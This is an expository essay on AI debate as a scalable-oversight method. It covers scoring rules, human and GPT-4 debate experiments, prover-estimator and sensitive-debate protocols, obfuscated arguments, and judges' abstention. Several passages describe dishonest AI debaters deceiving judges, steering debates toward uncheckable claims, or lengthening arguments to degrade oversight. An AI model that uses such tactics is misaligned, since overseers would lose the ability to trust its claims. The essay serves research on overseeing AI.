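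The judge's score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer, minus 0.05 for each extra round. Before this deduction, a judge who stopped at even odds scored −1, one who put 90 per cent on the right answer scored about −0.15, and one who put 99 per cent on the wrong answer scored about −6.6. Under this rule judges do best on average by stating exactly what they believe, so a judge who is 70 per cent sure should report 70 per cent. The rule sets no confidence threshold for a verdict, and a developer could decide afterwards which verdicts to treat as undecided. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach to Evaluating Large Language Model Confidence* points out that logarithmic scoring treats overconfidence and underconfidence alike, and proposes a measure, based on choices between answering and abstaining, that penalises overconfident errors more heavily.

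The 19 participants were 12 undergraduates from the university's competitive debate team, six members of the research team and a master's student with six years' experience of Jewish legal reasoning. They took turns as debaters and judges between February and August 2023. They were paid by the hour and ranked by score on leaderboards. The researchers compared debate with "consultancy", in which the judge questions a single expert who argues for the wrong answer half the time. They also repeated both formats with the language model GPT-4 in the expert roles, for a total of 413 sessions.

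| Setting | Sessions | Judge's accuracy | Average rounds | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 154 | 84% | 2.7 | −0.89 |
| Human consultancy | 96 | 74% | 4.0 | −1.24 |
| AI debate | 87 | 78% | 3.8 | −1.20 |
| AI consultancy | 76 | 80% | 4.2 | −1.16 |

The ten-point gap between human debate and human consultancy was only just statistically significant (p = 0.04), and the gap between the two AI formats was not significant. A consultancy judge can also refuse to be convinced, so the result supports Bowman's wish for an opponent as well as a demanding judge. Dishonest human consultants still deceived their judges 40 per cent of the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) cites two studies from 2024 that also found judges less accurate under consultancy.

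The average scores give more reason to doubt that judges know when to abstain. In three of the four settings, the average judge scored worse than one who declared even odds at the start and stopped. The penalty for extra rounds was only about 0.2 points for these judges, so without it they would still have scored close to −1, the score for even odds, despite choosing the right answer at least 74 per cent of the time. Their confident mistakes lost them roughly as many points as their correct verdicts gained. One piece of advice from the team's feedback sessions for dealing with AI debaters was to consider ending with low confidence if the debate was not providing much information.

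Human debate did better, but judges were still overconfident when they were most certain. When they put at least 95 per cent on an answer, they were right 88 per cent of the time. If a correct verdict earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 3, those verdicts are well worth giving. If a wrong one loses 9, they lose 20 points per 100 verdicts, and a developer would do better to ignore them all. Below 90 per cent, the judges tended to be underconfident. Across all final verdicts in human debates, stated confidence and accuracy differed by an average of 11 percentage points, compared with 17 in human consultancies. Judges also varied in skill, and the best two made no mistakes in the 36 human debates they judged between them.

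The paper does not report how many debates ended with low credence, so the share that would be decided at any given confidence threshold is unknown. Bowman's talk allows a rough estimate. He said the judge confidently chose the wrong answer on 6 or 7 per cent of the questions. If he meant a confidence of at least 95 per cent, at which 12 per cent of verdicts were wrong, then between 50 and 58 per cent of debates ended with that much confidence. The remaining verdicts would have been right about 80 per cent of the time. Treating them all as undecided would have raised accuracy from 84 to 88 per cent but given up nearly half of the verdicts, a much worse trade-off than the worked example suggests.

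Some of the mistakes look avoidable. In a third of the human debates that judges got wrong, they had stopped after a single round or immediately after changing their minds, so the debaters had no chance to answer their final reasoning. The team suggests requiring one more round in both situations. It had set the penalty for each round low enough that a judge who was 90 per cent confident would benefit from another round even if it raised their confidence by only two percentage points, but it suspects that judges also took their own time and effort into account. In 46 per cent of the mistakes, the honest debater had failed to make good use of evidence in the story. Stronger honest debaters might correct this, but dishonest debaters would improve too.

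The setting also favours debate. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) observes that most positive findings come from experiments that hide the source material from the judge, and that when the judge can see the material, debate can do worse than simply asking the judge the question. The participants were all people, and *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) suggests that AI judges may not gain in the same way.

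The New York team hoped that stated probabilities would let a debate fail gracefully when the arguments became too complex and reached a stalemate. The team did not find obfuscated arguments a significant problem in these debates, where a debater could quote the story to settle a disputed point. The judges' record therefore shows how people use the option to remain unsure on questions with checkable evidence, but not how they would use it on an argument like the one for F.

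## The view that an unsettled debate should count against the side making the claim

Developers can also put the burden of proof on the debater who makes the claim. A debater that cannot show its claim is true receives almost no reward, even if no one has found a mistake. Under this rule the judge does not have to recognise an obfuscated argument or declare the debate undecided.

Applied bluntly, the rule would reject every argument that is too long to check, including the sound ones. Prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues corrected in July 2026, is the most developed attempt to avoid this. The prover, Alice, answers the question and defends her answer. The estimator, Bob, attacks it by estimating how likely each part of her argument is to be wrong, and he does not have to find the error.

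### One round, step by step

Alice first states whether the claim is true, and Bob gives a probability that it is. A computer draws "true" or "false" at random with Bob's probability, and Alice receives a small opening reward if the draw agrees with her answer. Each round then has four steps:

1. Alice says whether Bob's estimate for the current claim is too high, too low or about right. She also breaks the claim into subclaims, using a rule for combining them that everyone accepted beforehand.
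2. Bob gives a probability for each subclaim. He may make one estimate depend on another, which lets him say that exactly two subclaims are false without saying which two.
3. The computer draws "true" or "false" for each subclaim from Bob's probabilities and applies the rule, which makes the current claim come out true (1) or false (0). Alice gains the gap between this result and Bob's earlier estimate if it lies in the direction she named, and loses the same amount if it lies in the other. Bob's reward is always the negative of hers.
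4. Alice picks one subclaim, which becomes the current claim for the next round.

After the last round, the judge directly decides only one small claim, and Alice wins or loses the gap between the judge's answer and Bob's estimate in the same way. Alice therefore has to say where Bob is wrong and in which direction.

An argument is stable if its conclusion survives small errors in its supporting claims. Suppose the parties agree that a drug works if more than half of twelve trials are sound and found a benefit, and Alice says that eight meet this standard. The claim fails only if at least two of the eight are flawed. Bob can therefore deny the claim outright by saying that exactly two are flawed and that each of the eight has a 75 per cent chance of being sound. An error of 25 percentage points on each trial becomes a 100-point error on the claim, so the argument multiplies errors by up to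 four. This multiplier is written ρ (rho).

The maximum reward is multiplied by ρ at each stage. With ρ = 4 and two rounds, the opening reward is worth up to 1/64, the first round up to 1/16, the second up to 1/4 and the judge's check up to 1. Suppose the drug does work, Alice knows the facts, and each trial rests on twelve pieces of evidence, eight of which hold up. The table shows what Alice earns on average, depending on when Bob stops lying.

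| Bob's estimate for the claim, then each good trial, then each good piece of evidence | Opening | First round | Second round | Judge's check | Alice's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100%, 100%, 100% (honest) | 1/64 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/64 |
| 0%, 100%, 100% | 0 | 1/16 | 0 | 0 | 1/16 |
| 0%, 75%, 100% | 0 | 0 | 1/16 | 0 | 1/16 |
| 0%, 75%, 93.75% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/16 | 1/16 |

Bob avoids losing the opening reward of 1/64 by denying a true claim, but he loses 1/16 later. He can divide his lie among more claims so that each contains a smaller part of it, but each time he does, the stakes rise by as much as the lie in each claim shrinks.

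### Why a false claim earns almost nothing

Now suppose the drug does not work, because two of the eight trials are flawed in ways that neither debater can identify. Bob gives the claim a 0 per cent chance of being true and each trial a 75 per cent chance of being sound. Alice gets no opening reward, and she has to bet against one of his estimates. If she says that a trial is sound, she gains 0.25 three times in four and loses 0.75 one time in four, which averages zero. Betting that the trial is flawed or saying that Bob's estimate is right also averages zero.

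The argument for F, with one false claim among 1,024, fails in the same way. Bob gives F a probability of zero and each of the two claims that support it 50 per cent, since exactly one of them is false. He gives each claim at the next level 75 per cent, and each claim at the tenth level 1,023 in 1,024. If Alice bets that one of the claims at the tenth level is true, she gains 1/1,024 nearly every time and loses 1,023/1,024 on the rare occasion when she picks the false one, so she again averages zero. Under the 2019 rule, Bob would have lost unless he could point to the false claim, but here he only needs to be honest about his uncertainty over which claim it is.

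These examples are easy because the errors are equally likely to be anywhere. In general, Alice may have partial hunches about where her argument is weak, and Bob's estimates must account for anything she could exploit. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an estimator can do this with only moderately more computation than the prover. Bob's estimates can be wrong as long as Alice cannot tell them apart from the truth, a property computer scientists call indistinguishability.

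The proof constructs Bob's strategy by repeatedly correcting his estimates wherever Alice could have beaten them. Each correction uses the true answers, which nobody has in practice, so the proof shows that a good estimator exists but not how to build one. Bob has to learn one through training. His computation also grows exponentially with the number of subclaims in a split, so Alice has to keep each split small.

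Bob must also have access to roughly what Alice knows. In the comments on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), a post that accompanied the first preprint, a reader asked what happens when Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob does not. Irving replied that if the two are similar models and Bob can see Alice's reasoning or context, she should be unable to hide things from him. If Alice is a stronger or very different model, this fails, and she can steer the debate towards subclaims on which she knows Bob is wrong. The rule then rewards her for knowing more than he does, whether or not she is right.

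### The guarantees and what they show about a training run

Theorists of debate distinguish completeness, which means that true claims can win, from soundness, which means that false claims do not. Prover-estimator debate has a guarantee for each, and both concern Alice's payoff over many debates.

For completeness, an honest prover earns on average at least

1/ρ^(d+1),

where *d* is the number of rounds. This requires an argument that multiplies errors by no more than ρ at each step, and a prover who knows the correct answer to every subclaim in it. With ρ = 4 and *d* = 2, she earns at least 1/4³, which is 1/64 or about 0.0156.

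For soundness, if the estimator responds well, any prover's average payoff is at most

(share of questions she answers correctly) × 1/ρ^(d+1) + η,

where η (eta) is a small error that the estimator can reduce with more computation. If ρ and *d* are as before, a prover who is right on 70 per cent of questions averages at most 0.7/64, or about 0.011, plus η.

Together the two guarantees limit how often a fully trained prover can be wrong. Suppose the prover has no stable argument for 5 per cent of the questions. By answering honestly she would average at least 0.95/64, so if training has found her best strategy, she averages at least that much. The soundness formula then implies that her error rate is at most 0.05 + 64η, or about 8 per cent if η is 0.0005. Her errors could all fall on the questions without stable arguments, since the guarantee gives her no reason to be right about those.

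A developer can also use the soundness formula to check whether training has worked, without knowing any correct answers. Rearranged, the formula implies that the share of correct answers is at least 64 × (average payoff − η). If the average payoff is 0.0125 and η is negligible, the prover is right at least 80 per cent of the time. If the average is only 0.005, the guarantee falls to 32 per cent. A low average does not prove that the answers are wrong, but it is a sign that training has not produced a prover worth trusting.

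This warning concerns the whole run, whereas an undecided verdict concerns one question. The payoff from a single debate is very weak evidence about whether its answer is right. In the false drug claim, Alice may win 0.0625 at the judge's check or lose 0.9375, depending on which piece of evidence she picks. The payoffs in such debates vary by about a quarter of a point around an average of zero, so it would take roughly a thousand of them to tell that average from 1/64. A developer with an average of 0.0125 over 10,000 debates would know that at least 8,000 answers were right but not which ones, and could not use the payoffs to decide whether to act on any particular answer.

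The check also assumes that Bob, the estimator, is playing well. If he has fallen behind, Alice, the prover, can earn a high payoff with wrong answers, and the developer will mistake this for success. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore recommend updating the estimator several times for each update of the prover. Ordinary training may still not achieve the required balance. Guan and Hou (2026) report in *When Debate Fails* that language models they trained with the protocol fell into degenerate strategies instead.

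### When a rejected claim may be true

The rule does not reliably distinguish a false claim from a true one that Alice can prove only with a delicate argument. Suppose a true claim depends on all of fifty steps being right, and each step depends in the same way on fifty smaller ones. Bob can give the claim 0 per cent, each step 98 per cent and each smaller step 99.96 per cent. These estimates are consistent with each other, because one wrong step in fifty is enough to make the claim false. Alice knows they are all too low, but when the judge confirms the last small step she gains only 0.0004, about a fortieth of the 1/64 that a stable argument would have earned her. A false claim earns about zero, and an η of even 0.001 is enough to hide the difference.

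An undecided verdict would at least record that nobody had settled the question. Treating unproven claims as false also affects what Alice learns. When the true answer to a question has only a delicate argument, she gets almost no reward whether she answers correctly or not, so training does not push her towards either answer. If she can choose which claims to make, she will learn to prefer those with robust support and will tend to leave out true findings that have only delicate arguments.

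In some fields this pressure could be useful. Brown-Cohen and Irving compare an obfuscated argument to a request to merge a code change that puts all the logic for a task into one giant function. The function is probably full of bugs, but the reviewer can't say where, and the author probably can't either. Rejecting the request may turn away code that works, but it gives the author a reason to break the next version into testable parts. The pressure helps only where a sturdier version of the argument exists.

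Brown-Cohen and Irving argue that stability is "required for usefulness, but not for safety". Without a stable argument, the protocol fails to reward true claims, but it still does not reward false ones. A developer who is unsure whether a question has a stable argument can therefore run the debate without risking that an obfuscated argument will win. However, training will fail to reinforce an unknown number of true answers. The 2019 rule has the opposite problem, because it can reward false claims.

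### Where stable arguments come from

Drug trials suit the rule because no single trial decides the question. Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare the requirement to a check used in meta-analysis, where researchers pool many studies and drop each one in turn to see how much the overall conclusion changes. They also prove that stable arguments exist whenever each judgement has enough independent evidence behind it. Their construction replaces each judgement with a majority vote over the pieces of evidence, an idea that the mathematician John von Neumann used in the 1950s to build reliable machines from unreliable parts. If five pieces of evidence are each right 90 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong less than 1 per cent of the time.

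This works only if the evidence is independent. Twelve trials that relied on the same faulty blood test could all be wrong, and asking the judge about each trial separately would not expose the problem. Someone has to know how the evidence was produced. Brown-Cohen and Irving leave open whether a human judge, given three pieces of evidence for a claim, could accurately tell whether they are independent.

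Mathematics usually lacks this kind of support, since one false step invalidates a proof however many other steps are correct. For some mathematical claims, a developer can instead have a program verify every step of the proof, and then doesn't need to estimate where an error might be. This works only for claims that someone can state in formal language and prove, so it does not help with an experimental design or a legal argument that depends on a long chain of judgements.

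### What the correction changed

The first preprint, from June 2025, contained an error, and the July 2026 version states the conditions and the payoffs differently. The main change is to the definition of a stable argument. In the first version, a stable argument had to shrink errors. In Brown-Cohen and Irving's example, if Bob believes each subclaim with 90 per cent probability, he should believe the main claim with, say, 95 per cent.

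The old definition considered only cases in which Bob's estimate for each subclaim stays close to the truth whatever he has assumed about the others. It left out correlated errors, although the protocol lets Bob make one estimate depend on another. Suppose a claim holds if at least three of five reports are right, and all five are. If Bob gives each report a 90 per cent chance of being right and treats them as independent, he should give the claim about 99 per cent. But he can instead say there is a one in six chance that exactly three reports are wrong, with every set of three equally likely. Each report still has a 90 per cent chance of being right, but the claim's probability drops to about 83 per cent. An error of 10 points on each report has become an error of nearly 17 points on the claim.

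In the corrected version, ρ measures the worst case, including errors that occur together. For the five reports it is 5/3. It is at least 1 whenever an argument's conclusion depends on its subclaims, because Bob can always make a decisive group of them fail together. Arguments therefore cannot shrink errors in the way the first version required, and the question becomes how quickly errors grow.

The honest prover's minimum payoff therefore changed from depending on the length of the question in the first preprint to depending on ρ and the number of rounds in the corrected one. Barnes pointed out in a comment on the 2025 post that the original definition excluded any argument in which errors accumulate, such as a proof that needs every step. The new measure is clearer about such arguments, giving one that needs all of its 50 steps ρ = 50. A developer may set ρ that high to allow the argument,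 but with two rounds the honest prover's guaranteed payoff then falls from 1/64 to 1/125,000, which is too small to learn from without an enormous number of debates.

### Losing outright for a fragile argument

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), which Brown-Cohen co-wrote, applies the burden of proof more directly. In its protocol, Bob can object that Alice's argument is too sensitive, and if he is right, she loses at once.

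In one example, an AI agent has written a social science paper. Alice claims that a statistical assumption in it is justified, and everyone will accept her claim if most of the sound published papers support the assumption. If she says that two thirds of them do, her conclusion can be wrong only if at least a quarter of the papers she counted as supporting it do not. In that case, Bob has at least a one in four chance of catching a false entry by checking one of those papers at random. If she instead says that 50 of 99 papers support the assumption, one bad paper would overturn her conclusion, and Bob would have to check all 50 to be sure of finding it. With the limit set at ρ = 4, Alice loses in this second case without anyone checking a paper, even if her count is right.

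If Alice's argument passes the test, the debate moves to the entry Bob picked, and she has to support that entry in the same way. Bob only has to know or estimate how much the conclusion depends on each entry, not which entries are false. In each run, he has at least a 1/ρ^d chance of catching a false claim, where d is the number of rounds. With ρ = 4 and two rounds, this is 1/16, so he would have about a 99 per cent chance of catching a false claim at least once in 72 runs. If a claim splits into 99 subclaims and each of those splits into 99 more, checking everything under it would take 9,801 judgements.

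Li and colleagues improve on prover-estimator debate: their guarantees hold for each question, not just on average, and honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. In the earlier protocol, Bob's best strategy depends on Alice's, so his training has to keep up with hers. An honest Alice with correct answers and a sufficiently stable argument wins every debate, so a developer could use the result to judge a single answer rather than a whole training run.

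The new protocol also keeps more of the distinction between "false" and "not shown". If Alice loses because her argument is too sensitive, nobody has refuted her claim, and a developer could record that outcome separately. If she loses at the judge's check, at least one of her answers was wrong, but her main claim could still be true. For example, if she listed eight favourable trials and only seven were sound, the drug would still pass the test of more than half, but she would lose whenever Bob picked the unsound one.

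The guarantees assume that the judge answers correctly. If the judge got 1 per cent of the final claims wrong, an honest Alice would lose at least one of 72 runs about half of the time. The developer could then no longer reject her at the first loss and would need more runs to compare her loss rate with the 1 in 16 expected of a liar. This works for random mistakes but not for a consistent bias. When a reader of Brown-Cohen and Irving's post asked about judges who rate every negative-sounding claim as improbable, Irving answered that such a bias can undermine the method before the rules of the debate have any effect.

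A cleverer rule could not remove the disadvantage to delicate arguments if it can only put questions to the judge. Li and colleagues prove that any such method needs at least (1 − 2*e*) × ρ^d judgements, where *e* is the chance of error the developer will accept and ρ is now the sensitivity of the argument. The argument for F splits in two ten times and fails if either half fails, so ρ is 2 and *d* is 10. To be right 95 per cent of the time, the judge would have to check at least 922 of the 1,024 claims, even with an honest Bob helping and the whole argument in view. The bound applies to a particular argument, so a claim may still be provable with fewer judgements if someone finds a sturdier argument for it.

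*How to Avoid Debate* (2026) removes the second debater and has a single AI system prove its answer to the judge, but it needs a similar condition. Either the answer must stay the same when a small fraction of the judge's replies are wrong, or the replies must follow a low-degree polynomial. The strongest results on interactive proofs exploit the structure of a computation. Li and colleagues think it implausible that developers could exploit the inner structure of human judgement in the same way, because they would essentially have to read the code that implements that judgement.

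## The view that undecided verdicts cannot rescue debate on the questions that matter most

Letting the judge abstain, or putting the burden of proof on the debater who makes the claim, makes it harder to win with an argument that nobody can check. Neither makes the argument easier to check. If the claim F is true and important, a judge who leaves it undecided has avoided a mistake, but the developers know no more about F than they did before the debate. The pessimistic view is that this will happen on many of the decisions people most want help with. The argument has three steps:

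1. A judge can trust an argument in a debate only if it is short enough to check or robust enough to survive a few errors.
2. Many important decisions rest on arguments that are neither.
3. A judge who is honest about what the debate has shown will therefore leave those decisions undecided.

Barnes and Christiano state the first two steps in their 2020 post. The third is an inference from those two, since the post never mentions abstention. Barnes came closest to it in a podcast interview with Filan (2021), where she said debate would be unusable if debates ended in draws all the time. She was explaining a rule that made debaters give up a little of their score to choose which claim to contest next. Without the rule, a dishonest debater could always steer towards a question that would end in a draw. Her remark applies equally to draws that happen because the honest argument is too long.

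The inference assumes that the judge notices when it cannot check an argument, but an overconfident judge would rule anyway. It also shows only that many important questions would go undecided, not that most undecided questions would be important. For example, whether a bridge can carry its load matters a great deal, and engineers can check the calculation line by line. There may be no checkable argument about which of two jokes is funnier, but the answer matters very little. However, people are likely to turn to debate when simpler checks have failed, so the questions debated will tend to be hard.

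### What an expert knows but cannot write down

Most of the disagreement is about the second step, which Barnes and Christiano present as a belief and do not try to measure. Their reason is that experts are often justified in being 90 per cent confident of an answer even when they could not, in a reasonable time, write an argument that would make a layperson equally confident. The expert's concepts keep the reasoning short. Without them the argument becomes very long, and the expert may trust the concepts because of experience rather than any argument.

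Suppose a doctor is right nine times out of ten about a certain kind of diagnosis. She writes out her reasoning as 200 steps, all of which must hold. If a lay judge in a debate sees only these steps and can be 99.5 per cent sure of each, and errors are independent, the chance that all 200 hold is only about 37 per cent. To match the 90 per cent confidence that the doctor's record justifies, the judge would have to be about 99.95 per cent sure of every step.

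Knowledge that a model has learned from many examples is especially hard to defend in this way. Barnes gave Filan the example of a debater who knows, only because it has worked before, that analysing a physics problem in terms of energy usually works better than analysing it in terms of forces. The debater could defend this rule by stating how often it succeeded in each half of its training examples and inviting its opponent to contest either figure. With a billion examples, about 30 halvings would lead to a single example that the judge could check. But the opponent would have to know which half's figure was false, and a model that learns efficiently doesn't store that information. Like the honest debater facing the 1,024 claims, the opponent would know that something is wrong but not where.

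Barnes and Christiano add that even if a model can spot any flaw in the long argument, it has to convince the judge that it can. Otherwise, the judge learns nothing from its failure to find one.

### What bounded debaters can verify

Barnes and Christiano also express the limit in terms of complexity theory, which sorts problems by the resources needed to solve or check them. Irving and colleagues had described how the class of problems a judge can handle grows with the number of exchanges in the debate. A judge answering alone can handle problems in P, which a computer can solve in a feasible time. If one debater gives the judge a written proof to check, it can handle NP. Each further exchange extends this to a higher class, and when the number of exchanges can grow with the size of the question, debate reaches PSPACE, which includes problems such as counting a collection far too large to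 list. The OpenAI team's rule for questioning an earlier copy of the opponent extended the result to NEXP, where even the proof may be exponentially long.

These results were attractive because nobody had to write the whole proof. If each claim in an argument rests on two others, a debate of 30 steps can test an argument with about a billion claims at the bottom. But this requires debaters with unlimited computing power, who always know which branch contains the error. Barnes and Christiano conclude that if the debaters can do only a feasible amount of computation, the judge can trust only conclusions in a class called MA.

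MA, short for Merlin–Arthur, is the class of claims with a proof short enough to write out and check in a manageable time. Merlin, who is powerful but untrustworthy, writes the proof, and Arthur checks it. Arthur may toss coins to decide what to check, and he may occasionally be wrong. A debater who can write out a million claims can defend an argument 20 levels deep. Going to 30 levels would add only ten steps to the debate but require a thousand times as much writing.

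The complexity classes are a rough guide to real systems. Irving and colleagues called them analogies and did not expect practical machine learning to reach all of PSPACE. Barnes and Christiano did not expect unlimited debaters either, but they hoped that a model's clever internal representations would let it navigate arguments too long to write out. They conclude that, in practice, arguments may have to be small relative to the computation used in training. Such arguments could still be far longer than a person could read.

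Even within this limit, debate can save a great deal of human effort. In the protocol that Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed in 2023, the honest debater writes out every step, the opponent points to one it says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. The judge can settle a million-step argument this way, but a debater still has to write it all out. According to *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, this can be impractical when the model has learned a shortcut, because the version that people can check might be about as long as the model's entire training data.

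The same post gives the drafting of a law as an example of an important decision. Robert Moses, who never held elected office, wrote New York state laws that gave him enormous power through a few phrases whose effect the legislators missed. A rival drafter who spotted such a phrase could show it to a judge, and debate would work well. If the rival had only learned from seeing many bills that this kind tends to go wrong, the judge would have nothing to check.

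### Narrower arguments, or trust in what the model has learned

Barnes and Christiano saw two ways forward. The first is to restrict debate to arguments in which debaters can reliably find flaws. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explores one way to do this. Suppose Alice claims, as before, that none of many intervals contains a factor of a large number. Bob multiplies two primes he chose, then puts the same kind of question about the product to a copy of Alice that has not seen the debate. Alice's argument implies that she can answer such questions. If the copy fails, Bob can move the debate to his own number, whose factors he knows, and win. If the copy succeeds, he has to find a flaw in Alice's original argument.

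This works only if Bob can produce solved examples that Alice cannot distinguish from the real question. The post describes a puzzle, built on a cryptographic hash function, for which he cannot feasibly do this. A commenter asked why the copy couldn't just say "I don't know". The reply was that that answer counts against Alice only if Bob's question is about as hard as hers, and that the researchers did not know how to state this condition in a useful form.

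The second way forward is to trust some of what a model has learned from data without defending it again in every debate. Barnes explained one such method, imitative generalisation, to Filan. Suppose people who know nothing about dog breeds have to label photographs, and every husky in the labelled examples is standing on snow. An ordinary image classifier may learn that snow means husky. Imitative generalisation searches for the best written instructions for labelling the photographs. It scores each set of instructions by how well people label the known examples when following it, and by how reasonable it seemed to people to begin with. "Snow means husky" fits the examples as well as "grey, fluffy and wolf-like means husky", but people find it much less reasonable. People then use the winning instructions to label new photographs, and the model trains on those labels.

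For debate, the instructions could include the rule about energy and forces. The developers would test the rule once against all the data, and debaters could then rely on it. The text might be far too long for anyone to read, so people would use debates to judge parts of it. Barnes said in 2021 that she knew of no version that seemed likely to work. The text would have to be understandable to people and about as easy to optimise as a neural network.

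### Robust evidence, and the need for only one good argument

In the paper on prover-estimator debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues dispute the second step. They argue that conclusions in empirical science and law usually draw on many uncertain pieces of evidence and so survive errors in a few of them. They also raise the hope, which they leave to future work to examine, that all the relevant problems either have this kind of support or are precise enough for a program to check, as mathematical proofs are. If so, the pessimist's important but uncheckable decisions would not exist. The doctor's diagnosis is the sort of case that might fit neither description.

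An argument can be robust enough without a dozen independent studies. A decision that depends on four things all being true multiplies errors by only four. The difficulty comes when each of the four depends on four more, and so on for five levels, which puts 1,024 claims at the bottom, as many as in the argument for F. The lower bound of Li and colleagues implies that, for any protocol that can only put questions to human judgement, the work of finding a flaw grows in proportion to the number of those claims.

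Brown-Cohen and colleagues also point out that a true claim needs only one stable argument, which training encourages Alice to look for. This makes the second step harder to establish, because a decision supported by one long and fragile argument may also have a stable one. But Alice has to be able to find it, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept that for some problems she may know only a fragile argument, in which case their protocol rejects her answer even though it is true.

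Li and colleagues add that people should be very suspicious of an argument that depends on every piece of evidence when each piece requires a fuzzy human judgement. This is a good reason for a judge not to accept the doctor's 200 steps, but not a reason to think her diagnosis is wrong, since her confidence never depended on them.

### Barnes's 2025 comment

Barnes returned to the problem in a June 2025 comment on the post by Brown-Cohen and Irving. She praised the technical work but did not think it should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods that break questions into parts. She also thought the paper's title, which promises to avoid obfuscation, was a bit misleading, and the corrected version of July 2026 has the same title.

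She described two kinds of hope. One is that the problem rarely arises in practice, either because obfuscated arguments are hard to construct for most claims or because most of what models know has a compact, stable argument. She thought it was easy to find knowledge without such an argument, as when a model learns to translate without seeing paired translations, but she allowed that these cases might be rare. She also conceded that the honest debaters in her physics experiments may have used the wrong tactics and could have relied more on independent lines of evidence. That possibility weakens the main practical evidence for the second step.

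The other hope is for a protocol that shows whether the debaters would have noticed a flaw if there had been one. They would have noticed one in the primality proof, but not in the argument about factors. A judge who knew this could accept some long, fragile arguments. Prover-estimator debate is not designed to do this, and Barnes said it does not solve the examples in her 2020 post.

Irving replied, "I agree with this!" He and Brown-Cohen had already written in their post that their work does not settle whether most questions have stable arguments in practice. In his reply, Irving added that most later experiments had been too underpowered to detect the problem, and that he hoped to see more studies with human participants and datasets designed to test for it.

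Jacob Pfau, who co-wrote UK AISI's safety case sketch, questioned Barnes's conclusion. The new work implied that obfuscated arguments threaten only completeness, and he thought this should be significant news to most people who knew of the problem. Barnes answered that she had always seen it that way. In her 2020 post, she had asked how to distinguish honest arguments from obfuscated ones, and had never denied that a judge could stay safe by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. This comes close to the third step of the pessimistic argument. Barnes and her critics agree that a cautious judge can avoid rewarding false claims, but they do not agree on how many true and important claims it would have to ignore.

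Pfau also expected language models to keep generalising usefully from questions with checkable answers to looser ones. He based this on experience with current models, not on debate experiments. If he is right, training on debates that a judge can settle may improve answers to questions that the judge cannot settle, and the practical issue is how hard it is to make this reliable. To find out how often stable arguments exist, he suggested debating whether a textbook uses one theorem to prove another, with only the debaters able to see the proof. A dishonest debater could offer a different, equally valid proof, so the honest one would have to argue about which proof is more natural. Pfau said it was unclear what independent evidence would look like for that kind of question.

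## Whether judges leave the right debates undecided

Leaving debates undecided raises accuracy only when the debates the judge doubts are the ones it would otherwise get wrong, so Barnes's cautious judge has to notice which arguments might be obfuscated. But an obfuscated argument gives the judge little reason to doubt it, so the judge may be most confident in the debates where it is guessing.

### One hundred debates

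Suppose a judge hears 100 debates. In 70 of them, the disputed point is short enough to check, and the judge picks the right side 95 per cent of the time. In the other 30, the arguments are too long to check, true and false cases look alike, and the judge is right half the time. If the judge must always name a winner, it gets an average of 66.5 short debates and 15 long ones right, or 81.5 per cent overall. If it leaves the 30 long debates undecided, its accuracy on the debates it decides is 95 per cent and its coverage is 70 per cent.

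Coverage of 70 per cent is no guarantee of that accuracy, which depends on the judge leaving out the right 30:

| What the judge leaves undecided | Coverage | Accuracy on decided debates |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% | 81.5% |
| The 30 long debates | 70% | 95% |
| 30 debates at random | 70% | 81.5% |
| 30 of the short debates | 70% | 76% |

A simple confidence threshold can produce the seemingly perverse result in the last row. After a short debate in which both sides make points worth weighing, a cautious judge may be only 75 per cent sure of an answer that is very likely right. After a long one, the same judge may be about 89 per cent sure if it expects false arguments to contain many bad steps, as in the debate over F. With a threshold of 80 per cent, this judge rules on the long debate and abstains on the short one.

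Letting the judge look up a few facts doesn't reliably help, and it can make matters worse by making the judge more confident but no better informed. A judge with five look-ups may spend one on a true but irrelevant statement, then trust the debater who made it. It may also check a claim that is right in substance but slightly wrong in wording, and count the resulting "no" against the honest side.

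The judge could instead use length as its warning sign and abstain whenever an argument is too long to check. That works in the example as long as the number of long debates stays at 30, but a debater can lengthen almost any debate by adding claims. The effect depends on which of the 70 short debates the dishonest debater lengthens:

| Share lengthened | Any short debates: coverage | Any short debates: accuracy | Only those it would lose: coverage | Only those it would lose: accuracy |
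|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 95% | 70% | 95% |
| Half | 35% | 95% | 37% | 90% |
| Nine in ten | 7% | 95% | 10% | 66% |

If the debater lengthens debates at random, the judge settles fewer questions but accuracy on decided debates stays at 95 per cent, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would not notice the problem. If the debater can tell which debates it is losing, accuracy falls too, because the judge has made a mistake in a growing share of the debates that stay short. Whether a debater has any reason to lengthen debates depends on the reward it gets for an undecided one.

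### How far people's confidence can be trusted

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* comes closest to providing a curve of accuracy against coverage for debate. The researchers chose ten scientific and technical developments that few laypeople know about, and for each wrote ten pairs of statements, with one true and one false statement in every pair. Two copies of the language model Claude Opus 4.5 debated each pair, with three turns of at most 100 words per side. Across five experiments, 507 participants recruited online chose a statement and rated their confidence from 0 to 100, both before and after the debate. About half began with a false belief about the general topic. Among those who read a debate and decided alone, accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent.

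The researchers then pooled participants who had decided alone with those who went on to discuss the debate in groups, and discarded the less confident verdicts. Accuracy was 61.3 per cent for all verdicts, 74.0 per cent for those with a confidence of at least 75, and 75.0 per cent for those with a confidence of at least 85, which made up 27.6 per cent of the total.

The judges' confidence was therefore somewhat informative, since verdicts below the higher bar were right only about 56 per cent of the time. But a quarter of the verdicts that met the bar were still wrong. Out of every 100 verdicts, it keeps about 21 right ones and 7 wrong ones. If a wrong verdict does three times as much harm as a right one does good, the good and harm from those 28 verdicts cancel out. Acting on them is then no better than ignoring the judges, though it is far better than acting on all 100, which would do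 a net harm equal to the good done by about 55 right verdicts. Raising the bar from 75 to 85 improved accuracy by only one percentage point, so a still higher bar might not have helped much.

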